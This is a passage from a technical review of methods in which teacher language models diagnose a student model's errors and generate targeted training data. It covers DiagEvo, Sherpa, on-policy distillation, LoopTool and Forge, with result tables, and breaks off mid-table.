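Khan and colleagues also ran each environment without feedback. In Open-Ended and Skill-List, the teacher then received random training questions instead of the student's errors. These two environments are identical when the skills are hidden, so they share one control. The student was a different small model for each subject: PaliGemma 3B for questions about images (GQA), Gemma 2 2B for mathematics, and Llama 3 8B for programming (LiveCodeBench).

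| Setting | GQA | MATH | LiveCodeBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 44.18 | 15.78 | 16.50 | |
| Open-Ended or Skill-List, no feedback | 43.48 | 19.78 | 16.50 | 1.10 |
| Open-Ended, with feedback | 47.90 | 23.44 | 18.91 | 4.60 |
| Skill-List, with feedback | 48.18 | 19.48 | 18.25 | 3.15 |
| Skill-Tree, no feedback | 49.53 | 17.15 | 16.50 | 2.24 |
| Skill-Tree, with feedback | 49.76 | 18.90 | 17.75 | 3.32 |

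Comparing teachers with and without feedback is close to the control that LLM2LLM lacked, because both work over several rounds. In Open-Ended, feedback made the average gain about four times as large. On the programming problems, students improved only when the teacher had feedback.

Sorting the errors by skill didn't help consistently. It worked slightly better than the unsorted list on GQA but worse on the other two tests, and on MATH the student did no better than without feedback. Khan and colleagues suggest that a teacher that chooses examples freely can concentrate on what it teaches well, whereas a list of skills may make it teach things it explains badly. A list of weak skills may therefore help the people supervising the training more than it helps the student.

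The Skill-Tree results are weaker evidence about diagnosis. The teacher with feedback followed a simple plan of expanding each tree to a fixed size and spreading the data evenly over the subskills, while the teacher without feedback chose its actions at random. The difference in their results may come more from the plan than from any use of the student's errors.

Feedback helped more on NaturalBench than on MnMs. NaturalBench asks paired questions about images, and one of its measures gives a point only when the student answers both questions about an image correctly. In Open-Ended, that score rose from 3.92% to 9% without feedback and to 29% with it. On MnMs, a test of planning with software tools, untargeted examples provided most of the gain. The share of correct plans rose from 37.3% to 62.1% without feedback and to 72.0% with it.

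Students also improved most on skills of medium difficulty. In Skill-Tree, Gemma gained almost nothing in calculus and optimisation, which are among the hardest areas of MATH, and got worse at trigonometry, one of the easier ones. Khan and colleagues point out the similarity to Vygotsky's theory. They also suggest that the hard skills may have improved little because GPT-4o had trouble writing good questions on them. Skills that were rare in the training data also improved less.

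### Whether a better list of skills helps

A teacher can target the right weakness only if its list of skills divides the subject usefully. Khan and colleagues tested this on GQA by replacing the inferred skills with categories that people had assigned to the questions. Teaching raised the student's score by 8.84 points to 53.02% with the human-assigned categories, compared with 4.00 points to 48.18% with the inferred skills.

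MATH had no human categories, so the researchers inferred a list of skills from the test questions, which the teacher wouldn't normally see. Using this list gave a score of 19.52%, compared with 18.25% for the ordinary list. But in their main results, the ordinary list scored 19.48%, which would leave almost no difference. The case for a better list of skills therefore depends on GQA.

The GQA result is consistent with IOA's tolerance of merged and split skills. Khan and colleagues replaced the whole list with one made by people, while He and colleagues changed only parts of a list that a model had written. Small changes to a list can have little effect even when a different list would work better.

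### Comparing two attempts at the same problem

A fixed list of skills can't include a weakness nobody thought of. Wei and colleagues instead build their list from the student's own failures. Their method, DiagEvo, is a form of *self-play*, in which one model (the challenger) writes questions and another (the solver) learns to answer them. As the solver improves, the challenger learns to write questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver.

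These questions have no answer key, so the solver answers each one twelve times and its most common answer serves as the key. DiagEvo keeps a question only if that answer makes up between 25% and 75% of the attempts and appears at least 1.6 times as often as the second most common answer. A split of six to three passes, for example, but five to four is too close. The solver then trains on the remaining questions, and its new attempts earn a reward when they match the key.

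A separate language model, the diagnostician, compares a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer. It finds the first step where their reasoning diverges and describes the cause in 10 to 20 words, without the details of the problem. If the attempts differ only because of an arithmetic or copying error, it reports that instead of naming a missing skill.

In one example, the solver had to find x in log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. Both attempts reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one checked that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value. The diagnostician recorded that the solver fails to check its solutions against the original conditions. A later question asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An early attempt accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1, while one from a later round rejected −2 and answered 3.

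DiagEvo stores each cause and counts how often it returns. This makes it more selective than a system that responds to every error, because a fault that recurs on new problems is less likely to be a slip. Counts also determine what the challenger writes next. The share of questions written without a target is:

share = F₁ / (F₁ + F / k)

F is the number of recorded failures from causes the solver hasn't yet mastered, F₁ is that number after the first round, and k is 0.5. If F still equals F₁, a third of the new questions are untargeted and two-thirds target known causes. If F falls to half of F₁, the split is even. A cause that accounts for 20% of the failures gets 20% of the targeted questions.

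DiagEvo marks a cause as mastered when the solver's answers to questions on it agree with one another at least 70% of the time on average. The challenger then stops targeting that cause directly but may combine it with an unmastered cause from the same area. If the cause leads to a new failure, the challenger targets it again.

On five mathematics tests, these versions of DiagEvo gave the following averages for Qwen3-8B:

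| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 63.4 |
| Untargeted questions only | 69.5 |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1 |
| Both, in a fixed ratio (best of three) | 71.2 |
| Both, in a ratio set by the failure counts | 72.3 |

Self-play without diagnosis provided 6.1 of the 8.9 points gained, and the full method added the other 2.8. Targeted questions alone worked only slightly better than untargeted ones, so most of that extra gain came from combining the two. Wei and colleagues suggest that untargeted questions keep the practice broad and reveal new weaknesses.

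Part of the advantage may have little to do with this solver's errors. The challenger's questions grew from an average of 46 words to 169 during training without the stored causes, but settled at about 73 with them. Any list of specific mathematical difficulties might have kept the questions short and varied. Giving the challenger causes collected from a different solver would test this, but Wei and colleagues didn't try it.

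Using the majority answer as the answer key also limits the method. By the fifth round, the majority answer was right 75% of the time with the full method, and 65% without the stored causes and the rule about runner-up answers, according to people who checked 200 questions. When the majority answer was wrong, the diagnostician could be comparing two wrong attempts or treating the correct one as the failure. The solver's average peaked in the fifth round and fell to 71.4 two rounds later.

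### Whether diagnosis needs a stronger teacher

DiagEvo's usual diagnostician has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the solver in these tests. Replacing it with a 235-billion-parameter model raised the average score only from 72.3 to 73.3, so this kind of diagnosis evidently doesn't require a large teacher. Diagnosis is easier than solving the problem from scratch because the diagnostician is given two complete attempts and only has to find where they diverge.

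Although the diagnostician was smaller than the solver, it may well have been better at mathematics. It had already learned to follow instructions, while the solver was a base model, which has had only general training on text. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the solver could diagnose its own attempts, or whether a diagnostician known to be worse at mathematics could diagnose them.

Experiments with weaker teachers don't settle the question either. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the average gain in Open-Ended fell from 4.60 points to 0.77. It fell less in the other two environments, to about 1.8 points, so a list of skills seems to help a weaker teacher. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the lessons in all three, so it may have diagnosed the student's errors correctly and then written poor examples. He and colleagues also tried a teacher with only 7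 billion parameters. Their 3-billion-parameter student averaged 31.2% across nine tests, almost the same as the 31.3% with o1 as the teacher, but these scores are subject to the same doubts as the others.

Like Xiaomi's search for inconsistent readings, DiagEvo can miss an error that the student makes every time. A student that always adds numerators and denominators will answer 1/2 + 1/3 with 2/5 all twelve times, so DiagEvo has no better attempt to compare and discards the question as too easy. If this fault were already on the list of causes, the agreement would count towards marking it as mastered, even though the student still makes the error. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

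Finding such an error takes information from outside the student, such as an answer key, a program that checks the sum, or a model that doesn't make the same mistake. That model has to be right where the student is wrong, but it doesn't have to be stronger in general. DeepSeek V4 Flash shared many of GPT-6 Astra's errors on redefined words, so a stronger model won't always meet this requirement.

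## Training a teacher on whether its student improves

In IOA, researchers decided in advance how the teacher should teach, from the order of the skills to the style of the lessons. Reinforcement learning lets researchers leave more of these decisions to training. The teacher tries several ways of teaching the same student, and training makes the most successful ones more likely. If diagnosing a student's errors helps the student improve, a teacher trained this way should learn to do it.

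In *SHERPA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher, Qwen3-8B, on whether its student improved. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, had frozen weights, so it could learn only from the conversation in its prompt. The student's accuracy after a lesson was 48.6% with the untrained teacher and 69.0% with the trained one. But the trained teacher was worse at locating the student's mistakes, so better diagnosis probably doesn't explain the improvement.

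### How a Sherpa lesson works

Each lesson covers one problem from MATH. Xu and colleagues removed problems that the teacher couldn't solve and problems that the student could already solve alone, which left 759 for training and 528 for testing. A lesson has three stages:

1. The teacher solves the problem and keeps its solution as private notes.
2. The teacher sends the student up to ten messages, and the student replies to each. The teacher can reason privately before each message, and it can end the lesson early.
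3. The student solves the same problem from scratch eight times with the conversation in its prompt, and eight times without it.

The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy after the lesson minus its accuracy without it. If the student gets three of eight attempts right without the lesson and six of eight right after it, the reward is 6/8 − 3/8 = 0.375.

This test is easier than it sounds because the student never has to apply the lesson to a new problem, and the teacher may work through every step except the last. A higher score shows that the conversation helped with this problem, but the student may not have learned a method it could use on others.

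### Gates that block the wrong style of teaching

Two gates check each of the teacher's messages before the student sees it. In the first, a language model looks for the correct answer, or a calculation that works out to it, and blocks the message if it finds one. The second gate blocks messages that don't suit the student's assigned preference. There are six preferences:

| Preference | What a message has to do | Used in training |
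|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Identify something right, wrong or missing in the student's latest attempt, and explain why | Yes |
| Subgoal | State the current subgoal and how it helps to reach the overall goal | Yes |
| Contrast | Compare two plausible choices for the same step and explain the key difference | Yes |
| Causal | Explain why a step or claim holds | No |
| Step | Carry out exactly one new step, explain it briefly, and stop | No |
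| Verification | Check an earlier result by a different method | No |

A seventh type of student has no preference and faces only the first gate. Xu and colleagues trained one teacher on this type alone and another on a mix of this type and the three types marked "Yes". They kept the other three types for testing.

When a gate blocks a message, the student model never receives it. A script replies instead and gives the reason. For a student with the Attempt preference, the script might ask the teacher to point out which part of the last attempt is wrong and why. These replies state the preference almost outright, so the teacher has little to infer.

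A preference is also different from a misconception. All seven types of student are the same small model, so they tend to make the same errors and differ only in which messages they respond to.

Training gives a blocked message no credit for the student's later success. For each problem, the teacher gives eight lessons to the same type of student. Each message's score is its credit minus the average credit for messages at the same point in the other lessons. Suppose the student's reward is 0.375 and the average credit at the third message is 0.20. If the gates accepted the third message, it scores 0.375 − 0.20 = +0.175. If they blocked it, it scores 0 − 0.20 = −0.20, so training makes similar messages less likely without an explicit penalty.

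This rule had only a small effect. After 500 of the 1,500 training updates, student accuracy was 59.5% with the rule and 58.6% when every message shared the credit. Adding a penalty for blocked messages didn't help, and a large one lowered the final accuracy from 69.0% to 57.5%.

### Results with simulated students

The student solved 36% of the test problems without a lesson, and the table gives its accuracy after one. The table includes PedagogicalRL, a 2025 method that also rewards the teacher for the student's success but adds a language model's judgments of whether the teacher was helpful and whether it gave away the answer. Xu and colleagues retrained PedagogicalRL on the same teacher model.

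| Teacher | No preference | Attempt | Average of six preferences | All seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 53.2 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 48.6 |
| PedagogicalRL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 |
| Sherpa, students without preferences | 63.1 | 58.8 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| Sherpa, Attempt students only | 73.1 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| Sherpa, Subgoal students only | 78.7 | 79.2 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Sherpa, varied students | 76.2 | 78.2 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
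| Gemini 3.8 Flash, no extra training | 78.1 | 79.2 | 68.7 | 70.1 |

The teacher trained on varied students beat the untrained one with every type of student, including the three types it was not trained with. Two more training runs gave similar results, and the average over all three runs was 68.9%. Llama 3.1 8B, a student from another model family, scored 53.5% after lessons from the trained teacher and 37.5% after lessons from the untrained one.

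### How far the gates produce the result

On average, 57.4% of messages from the teacher with varied training passed the gates, compared with 44.6% from the untrained teacher. A student with a preference can't benefit from a message that never reaches it, so some of the trained teacher's advantage must come from getting more messages through.

Students without a preference accept any style of teaching. About 83% of each teacher's messages reached them, yet their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 76.2% with the trained teacher. This 23-point gain is larger than the average 20-point gain for students with preferences, so most of the improvement can't come from matching the student's preference. The trained teacher's messages were more useful to this student model in general.

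They were also more useful from the start. Among students without a preference, the first message to get through from the untrained teacher barely changed accuracy. The first message from the teacher trained only on such students raised it by 13 points, and the first from the teacher trained on varied students raised it by 28. The gates may have caused this difference during training. A message has to state a goal, explain a mistake or compare two options to get past them, and messages with that much content seem to help even students that don't require it.

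Results from the teachers trained on a single preference support this explanation. Overall accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between training on Subgoal students alone and training on varied students, which is less than the variation between training runs. The Subgoal teacher did better with Attempt students (79.2%) than the teacher trained on Attempt students (72.5%). Xu and colleagues suggest that subgoals are particularly helpful to this student model. Variety mattered more for preferences the teachers hadn't seen in training, where varied training scored 65.1% and Subgoal training 59.9%.

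The researchers contrast their approach with methods that define good teaching in advance. But their gates also use definitions of good teaching from education research, and training on students without those gates gave only 52.0%. Sherpa shows that rewarding a student's improvement works well in combination with such definitions, but it is much weaker evidence that adapting to the individual student produced the gain.

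### Better teaching scores but weaker diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also tested the teachers on MathTutorBench, a set of tests for mathematics tutors. One test asks for the first wrong step in a student's solution. In others, the tutor writes a reply to a student, and a scoring model compares it with a human teacher's reply. The last column below shows the percentage of comparisons the tutor's reply won.

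| Teacher | Locating the mistake | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 37.1 | 52.5 |
| PedagogicalRL | 18.7 | 63.2 |
| Sherpa, students without preferences | 32.8 | 73.4 |
| Sherpa, Attempt students only | 27.5 | 57.4 |
| Sherpa, varied students | 30.3 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.3 | 72.4 |

Every trained teacher wrote better replies than the untrained model but was worse at locating mistakes. The teacher trained only on students that demand a diagnosis of their latest attempt lost almost 10 points on that skill. The teacher trained on varied students still became slightly better at judging whether a solution was correct and at correcting mistakes.

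The Attempt gate does little to encourage accurate diagnosis. Its instructions are to judge the teaching approach, "not mathematical correctness", so a message can pass by naming a step and giving a reason, even if the step is the wrong one. Training penalizes an inaccurate diagnosis only if it makes the student less likely to solve the problem.

The gate also accepts the first message automatically, because the student hasn't attempted anything yet. With varied training, that message raised the accuracy of Attempt students by 29 points. Even these students therefore made about two-thirds of their gain from a full lesson before the teacher had seen any work to diagnose.

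Gemini 3.8 Flash found far more mistakes than any of the smaller models, but students learned only about as much from it as from the teacher trained on varied students. In this setting, a teacher can raise a student's score without being good at finding the wrong step. Diagnosis might matter more if students were tested on new problems, because they could repeat an error that the lesson didn't correct.

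### Students with preferences only in their prompts

A simpler way to create varied students is to describe a preference in each student's prompt. Xu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.6-Luna as the teacher. They gave the teacher one of six teaching styles and each student one of six preferences, so that some pairs matched and others didn't. They used 50 problems and repeated the experiment with gated students.

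Prompted students did not clearly gain more from matched teaching. They were supposed to complain and stop when the teaching didn't suit them. About 65% of their replies to mismatched teaching contained the complaint, but only 29% contained nothing else. In most of the others, the student complained and then kept solving the problem. This resembles the earlier finding that language models playing students correct themselves just as readily after the wrong diagnosis as after the right one.

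To look for natural differences, the researchers also tried the same six teaching styles on Qwen, Gemma and Llama students without preferences or gates. Some improved much more than others, but they responded to the styles in a similar pattern.

The gated students gained more from matched teaching because the gates ensured they would. Xu and colleagues had to build in the differences that their teacher learned to handle, so the experiment can't show whether real learners, human or machine, need different styles of teaching.

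### What high-school teachers thought of the replies

Xu and colleagues asked 96 high-school teachers to compare short replies from the untrained model and the teacher model trained on varied students. Both models replied to 80 real tutoring conversations in which the student's answer was wrong. Each conversation had four versions, made by adding a sentence in which the student asks for a particular kind of help, such as a comparison of two approaches. The high-school teachers judged which reply taught the student better, without being told which model had written each one.

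Each pair of replies received three judgments. The trained model won 728 of the 960 judgments (79.6% excluding ties), the untrained model won 187, and 45 were ties. The trained model's advantage was similar for kinds of help covered in training and kinds that weren't. The judges mostly praised it for following the student's request. Some preferred the untrained model because the trained one's explanations could be overwhelming.

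The high-school teachers judged replies but didn't teach students, so the result doesn't show that students would learn more. It also doesn't show whether the model can work out what a student needs, because the student asks for it directly.

In one conversation, a student has to find b in the function tan(b(x − c)), whose asymptotes are 2π apart. The student thinks b is 2π and asks for a couple of approaches to compare. The untrained model goes straight to the solution, b = ±1/2. The trained model offers two approaches and starts on the first. Neither reply points out that the student has confused b with the period, although both models were told to check the student's last message and correct any problem first.

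### Rewarding explanations that a student can follow

Sherpa's teacher reads the student's replies, but a teacher can also fit its explanations to a student without seeing any of the student's work. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter teacher a problem and its solution, and trained it to write an explanation that connects them. Students then trained on the explanations.

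The reward has two parts:

reward = S − 3 × K

S measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution, given the problem and the explanation. It is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens, plus a small term for the least probable one. K measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's at each token of the explanation, again with a small term for the worst case. The teacher predicts each token with the solution in its input, while the student's input contains only the problem and the explanation so far. A large K means that the explanation contains steps the student would be unlikely to produce.

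The second part prevents a shortcut. If the reward were S alone, the teacher could simply repeat the answer. The following numbers are invented:

| Explanation | S | K | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through the problem in small steps | −0.35 | 0.12 | −0.71 |
| States the answer immediately | −0.01 | 0.56 | −1.69 |

The second explanation makes the solution almost certain but scores worse, because a student that has seen only the problem couldn't have predicted it.

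Cetin and colleagues compared the small teacher's explanations with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times larger, had written and another model had tidied up. Both sets covered the same 17,000 or so problems. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 39.2% on three tests of mathematics and science before training, 46.6% after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 49.5% after training on the small teacher's explanations. On the AIME competition, the small teacher's advantage was one problem out of 30. With only 1,000 training problems, the student averaged 42.4% with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 47.4% with the small teacher's explanations.

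Another experiment tested the reward more directly. Before any reinforcement learning, the teacher wrote sixteen explanations for each problem. The researchers ranked them by reward and trained sixteen students, the first on the top-ranked explanations, the second on the second-ranked, and so on. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations generally did better, with a correlation above 0.89. All the explanations came from the same teacher and covered the same problems, so the reward identifies useful explanations.

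But the reward may not be specific to one student. The explanations, which a smaller model had scored during training, also raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter student from 53.2% to 73.2%. Cetin and colleagues found that a different 7-billion-parameter student from the same model family gave the explanations similar scores. The reward seems to favour explanations that many models can follow, and two students with different misconceptions would receive the same text.

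### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher's feedback does depend on what the individual student writes. The teacher calculates how probable it would have found each token of the student's answer, and training aims to minimise this loss:

loss = average over the student's answers y of log [p_S(y | x) / p_T(y | x)]

Here x is the problem, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to an answer. The loss is high when the student often writes answers that the teacher finds improbable. Many versions turn it into a separate score for each token:

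score = log p_T(token | text so far) − log p_S(token | text so far)

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive score and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose that a student adding 1/2 and 1/3 writes "So the denominator is 5". With invented probabilities, three of its tokens might score as follows:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
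|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.2 |
| denominator | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.1 |

The low score for "5" marks the student's mistake without an explanation or the rewritten attempt that personalised distillation requires. But "So" scores almost as low, perhaps only because the teacher is more likely to begin with "First". A low score can therefore reflect either a mistake or a difference in wording.

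*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the size of a teacher's corrections to style and to mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 8,192 answers to mathematics problems, and a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored each token. Ignoring sign, the average score was 1.23 for style tokens, such as connecting words and formatting, and 0.35 for mathematical tokens, so corrections to style tokens were 3.5 times as large. But the answers contained about eight times as many mathematical tokens, so by a rough calculation mathematics accounted for about twice as much of the total correction.

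The SD-OPD variant takes only the direction of each correction from the teacher. The size depends on how much the student's probability for a token has changed from its base model's. If the student gives a token a higher probability than its base model did, and the teacher gives it a higher one still, training raises the student's probability further. If the student's probability has risen but the teacher's is lower than the student's, or the reverse, SD-OPD makes no correction.

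With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student averaged 25.0% on six mathematics tests before training, 42.9% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 52.6% after SD-OPD. Across five teacher-student pairs, SD-OPD beat ordinary distillation by 7.8 to 10.4 points. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 76.1%, slightly more than its 30-billion-parameter teacher's 73.8%. Without the teacher's guidance on direction, the small student wrote answers of only 5 to 13 tokens and solved no problems.

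The teacher's judgment of which way to correct the student was therefore essential, but the strength of its disagreement was a poor guide to the right size for a correction. It is less clear that the gain came from paying less attention to style. In the answers that Fang and colleagues analysed, their method lowered the ratio between style and mathematics only from 3.5 to 3.1. For most teachers, SD-OPD also had a limit on very large corrections that the ordinary method lacked. Keeping the selected corrections but taking their size from the teacher would separate these explanations, but neither of the two ablations did this.

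### Writing questions for one student and teacher

On-policy distillation can correct only the mistakes that come up in the student's answers, so the choice of questions matters. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write questions that bring out useful disagreement between a particular student and its teacher. The question writer starts as a copy of the student. For each question it writes, the student produces an answer, and the method gives every token of that answer a score:

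token score = disagreement × compatibility

Disagreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. Compatibility is the total probability the teacher assigns to the student's sixteen most likely tokens. Suppose the next token is a denominator, and the student gives 5 a higher probability than 6, while the teacher gives 6 a much higher probability than 5. If disagreement is 0.8 and compatibility is 0.9, the token's score is their product, 0.72. If the teacher instead gave most of its probability to a token outside the student's top sixteen, compatibility might be only 0.1, and the score could then be at most 0.1.

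The second factor favours corrections within the student's reach, which makes it roughly comparable to the zone of proximal development. To calculate a question's reward, the system adds up the token scores, divides the total by the square root of the answer's length, and then reduces the result for long answers and for questions similar to others in the same batch. This requires no answer key, so the system never establishes whether the student is wrong.

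After training the writer, Sun and colleagues had it generate 20,000 questions, removed faulty and repetitive ones, and used the rest for ordinary on-policy distillation. They compared these questions with several alternatives, including questions the writer generated before training. The table gives average scores on six tests in each subject.

| Student, subject and teacher | Before | Untrained writer | Real questions | Real questions with the most disagreement | Trained writer | Teacher's score |
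|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics, 4B teacher | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mathematics, 7B teacher | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming, 4B teacher | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming, 30B teacher | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 32.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |

The untrained writer serves as an untargeted control. Its questions produced 15.4 of the 20.5 points gained by the first student. In programming with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, they produced only 0.8 of the 7.0 points, so most of that gain came from optimising the questions. The same student learned more from the weaker of the two programming teachers.

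Sun and colleagues also tried starting the question writer from the teacher instead of the student. Before this writer was trained on feedback from the student and teacher, its questions were less effective than those from the trained student-based writer. After training, the two performed similarly. But the comparisons don't include questions optimised for a different student and teacher, so some of the training's benefit may come from learning to write questions that would suit any student.

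Disagreement between the teacher and student can focus training on a real mistake. In one example, the student had to arrange some letters with B and S kept together. It correctly treated the pair as one item, but then counted three items instead of four. The highest token scores fell around these decisions, including the wrong count. In another wrong answer, to a geometry problem, much of the text was routine algebra on which the teacher and student agreed.

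To check whether disagreement predicts learning, the researchers gave copies of the Qwen3-1.7B student a single training update on each of 1,500 real mathematics questions. They then measured how much closer the student's predictions moved to the teacher's on other questions. This change had a correlation of 0.73 with disagreement, which fell to 0.39 after they accounted for answer length, how often the student solved the question and its uncertainty. Closer agreement with the teacher does not necessarily mean more correct answers. When the researchers trained students on five sets of questions ranked by the score, accuracy rose from 41.1% for the lowest set to 43.5% for the fourth and was 43.1% for the highest.

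Questions written for an earlier version of the student should become less suitable as it improves, so Sun and colleagues repeated the whole process twice for the programming student with the 30-billion-parameter teacher. The first round raised the student's average score on three of the tests from 29.0% to 40.5%, but the next two rounds together added only half a percentage point. In projected distillation, by contrast, corrections worked much better when the teacher kept renewing them. New questions may have made so little difference here because on-policy distillation always scores the student's current answers, even to old questions.

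## Using failure diagnosis to improve agents and repair unsafe behaviour

Most of the students described so far answered self-contained questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, usually by calling software tools. It can therefore also fail by picking the wrong tool, skipping a step or stopping too early. Khan and colleagues tried DataEnvGym on one test of planning with tools. Later projects use diagnosed failures to train agents and make models safer, without involving human pupils.

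### Finding and correcting errors in tool calls

To call a tool, a model writes the tool's name and inputs, such as a username, in a fixed format that a program can run. *LoopTool* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to do this. Its teacher, Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, wrote the practice conversations, judged the student's errors and turned them into new examples.

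LoopTool trains the student with reinforcement learning. The student answers each request sixteen times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if its tool calls match the reference answer (the *label*) and 0 if they don't. As with Sherpa's messages, an answer's score is its reward minus the average reward, but LoopTool also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards.

If four of the sixteen answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, the student has no difference to learn from. It therefore learns only from requests it gets right sometimes but not always, and these change as it improves.

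After each round, LoopTool tests the student on the requests it has just trained on. The student answers each one once, choosing the most probable token at every step. An answer that differs from the label isn't necessarily wrong, because the teacher made mistakes when it wrote the labels. Qwen3-32B compares the two answers and gives one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What LoopTool does |
|---|---|
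| The student is wrong | Keeps the example for the next round |
| The label is wrong | Replaces the label with the student's answer |
| Both are right | Keeps the example only if the student was unsure |
| Both are wrong | Discards the example |

In one case, a user asked how the euro and the pound had moved against the dollar. The label had the currencies the wrong way round, so the student's answer replaced it. But the judge is the same model that wrote the labels, so it may miss errors it tends to make.

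The judge also explains each error in a sentence or two. The teacher then receives the conversation, the right and wrong calls and the explanation, and writes four new examples with the same difficulty in a different setting. In one case, a user asked to log in to a support system and see all the tickets he had created, but the student logged in without fetching the tickets. In the new example, a different user logs in and lists only her open tickets, which keeps the two steps and adds a condition.

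LoopTool's teacher is shown the student's wrong answer when it writes new examples, while LLM2LLM's teacher was not. But it considers one failure at a time, so it doesn't look for a wrong rule behind several of them. Some of the new examples don't target the student's errors, because LoopTool also writes variants of examples that had faulty labels, where the mistake was the teacher's.

Each round used 18,304 examples. Past failures and new examples based on them made up 46% of the second round and 65% of the fourth. The rest were requests the student had answered correctly but with low confidence, and original examples it hadn't yet seen.

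### What the new examples contributed

After four rounds of training, the student's score on BFCL-v3, a tool-use test with 4,951 questions, rose from 66.3% to 74.9%. Qwen3-32B, which produced the student's training data, scored 69.3%. On a second test, ACEBench, the student's score rose from 67.1% to 73.4%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for Qwen3-32B.

The student was already ahead of its teacher, Qwen3-32B, after the first round, when it scored 71.2% on BFCL-v3 having trained only on the original conversations, so diagnosis can't be what put it ahead. That round also provided more than half of the total gain. The student probably overtook the larger model because it had practised on thousands of checked tool calls and was rewarded for getting them right, while Qwen3-32B had no such training in this experiment.

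For the second and third rounds, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the training data at a time:

| Training data | Score after round 2 | Score after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Full LoopTool | 73.00 | 74.34 |
| No new examples | 71.50 | 73.12 |
| Repeated failures instead of new examples | 72.38 | 73.43 |
| Low-confidence requests instead of new examples | 72.50 | 73.28 |
| No check of the labels | 71.30 | 72.61 |

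Reusing the failures unchanged helped less than adding new examples. In the third round, repeating them scored only 0.3 points higher than leaving out the new examples, whereas the new examples added 1.2 points. In the second round, repetition produced more than half of the gain that the new examples did. Zhang and colleagues also retested the students on the original failures, and those trained on new variants did better than those that had seen the same failures again.

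Checking the labels mattered more than writing new examples. Without the check, the second round barely improved on the first, because the student was trained to give some wrong answers and the teacher wrote variants of them.

The new examples beat low-confidence requests by only 0.5 points in one round and 1.1 in the other, a small margin for a test of this size. The comparison also lacks an untargeted control in which Qwen3-32B writes the same number of new examples from randomly chosen requests. Training for just as long on the original conversations gave much smaller gains, and the score fell after the third round. This shows that the student needed new material, but not that the material had to come from its failures.

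The student also became less likely to call tools. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 87.7% on requests that no tool fitted, but fell from 77.8% to 61.1% on requests that needed one. The drop is probably three questions out of 18, since every published score in that category is a multiple of 1/18. But it is the kind of side effect to expect when a correction also affects cases it wasn't meant for.

### Deciding where a correction should apply

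LoopTool's new examples show the student model where the correction is needed, but not where it would be a mistake. A model that has practised fetching tickets after logging in might start fetching them even when the user only wants to log in. Similarly, a pupil who learns never to combine the denominators of fractions will get multiplication wrong.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) introduces Forge, a system that writes examples of both kinds. In the main experiments, the student was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and the teacher was GPT-5.5. The teacher improves the student's performance by rewriting the instructions in the student's prompt, while the student's weights stay fixed.

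In each step, the student tries a small batch of tasks, and the teacher reads the failures and proposes new instructions. Forge keeps the new instructions only if the student does better on the same batch. The teacher also files each failure under a *failure mode*, a description of what went wrong that leaves out the details of the task. It can use an existing description, improve it or add a new one. When the score on a separate validation set hasn't improved for fifteen steps, the teacher writes new training examples, with more for the most common failure modes.

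Two failures from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps, show how this works. In one, the agent was asked to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it looked only at the first page of results. In the other, it was asked to accept all payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo, but accepted only two of ten. The teacher classified both failures as incomplete search.

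This is one of the clearest cases of a misconception in an agent. The agent assumes the first page is the full list, which lets us predict errors in apps it hasn't used yet. A list of failed tasks would have shown only that the agent had trouble with Spotify and Venmo.

For each failure mode, the teacher writes four kinds of examples. One set came from a question about which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a particular Emmy Awards ceremony. The student answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key listed his full name, "Michael Andrew Fox".

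| Kind of example | New question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the correction applies | What is the full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black*? | Willard Carroll Smith II |
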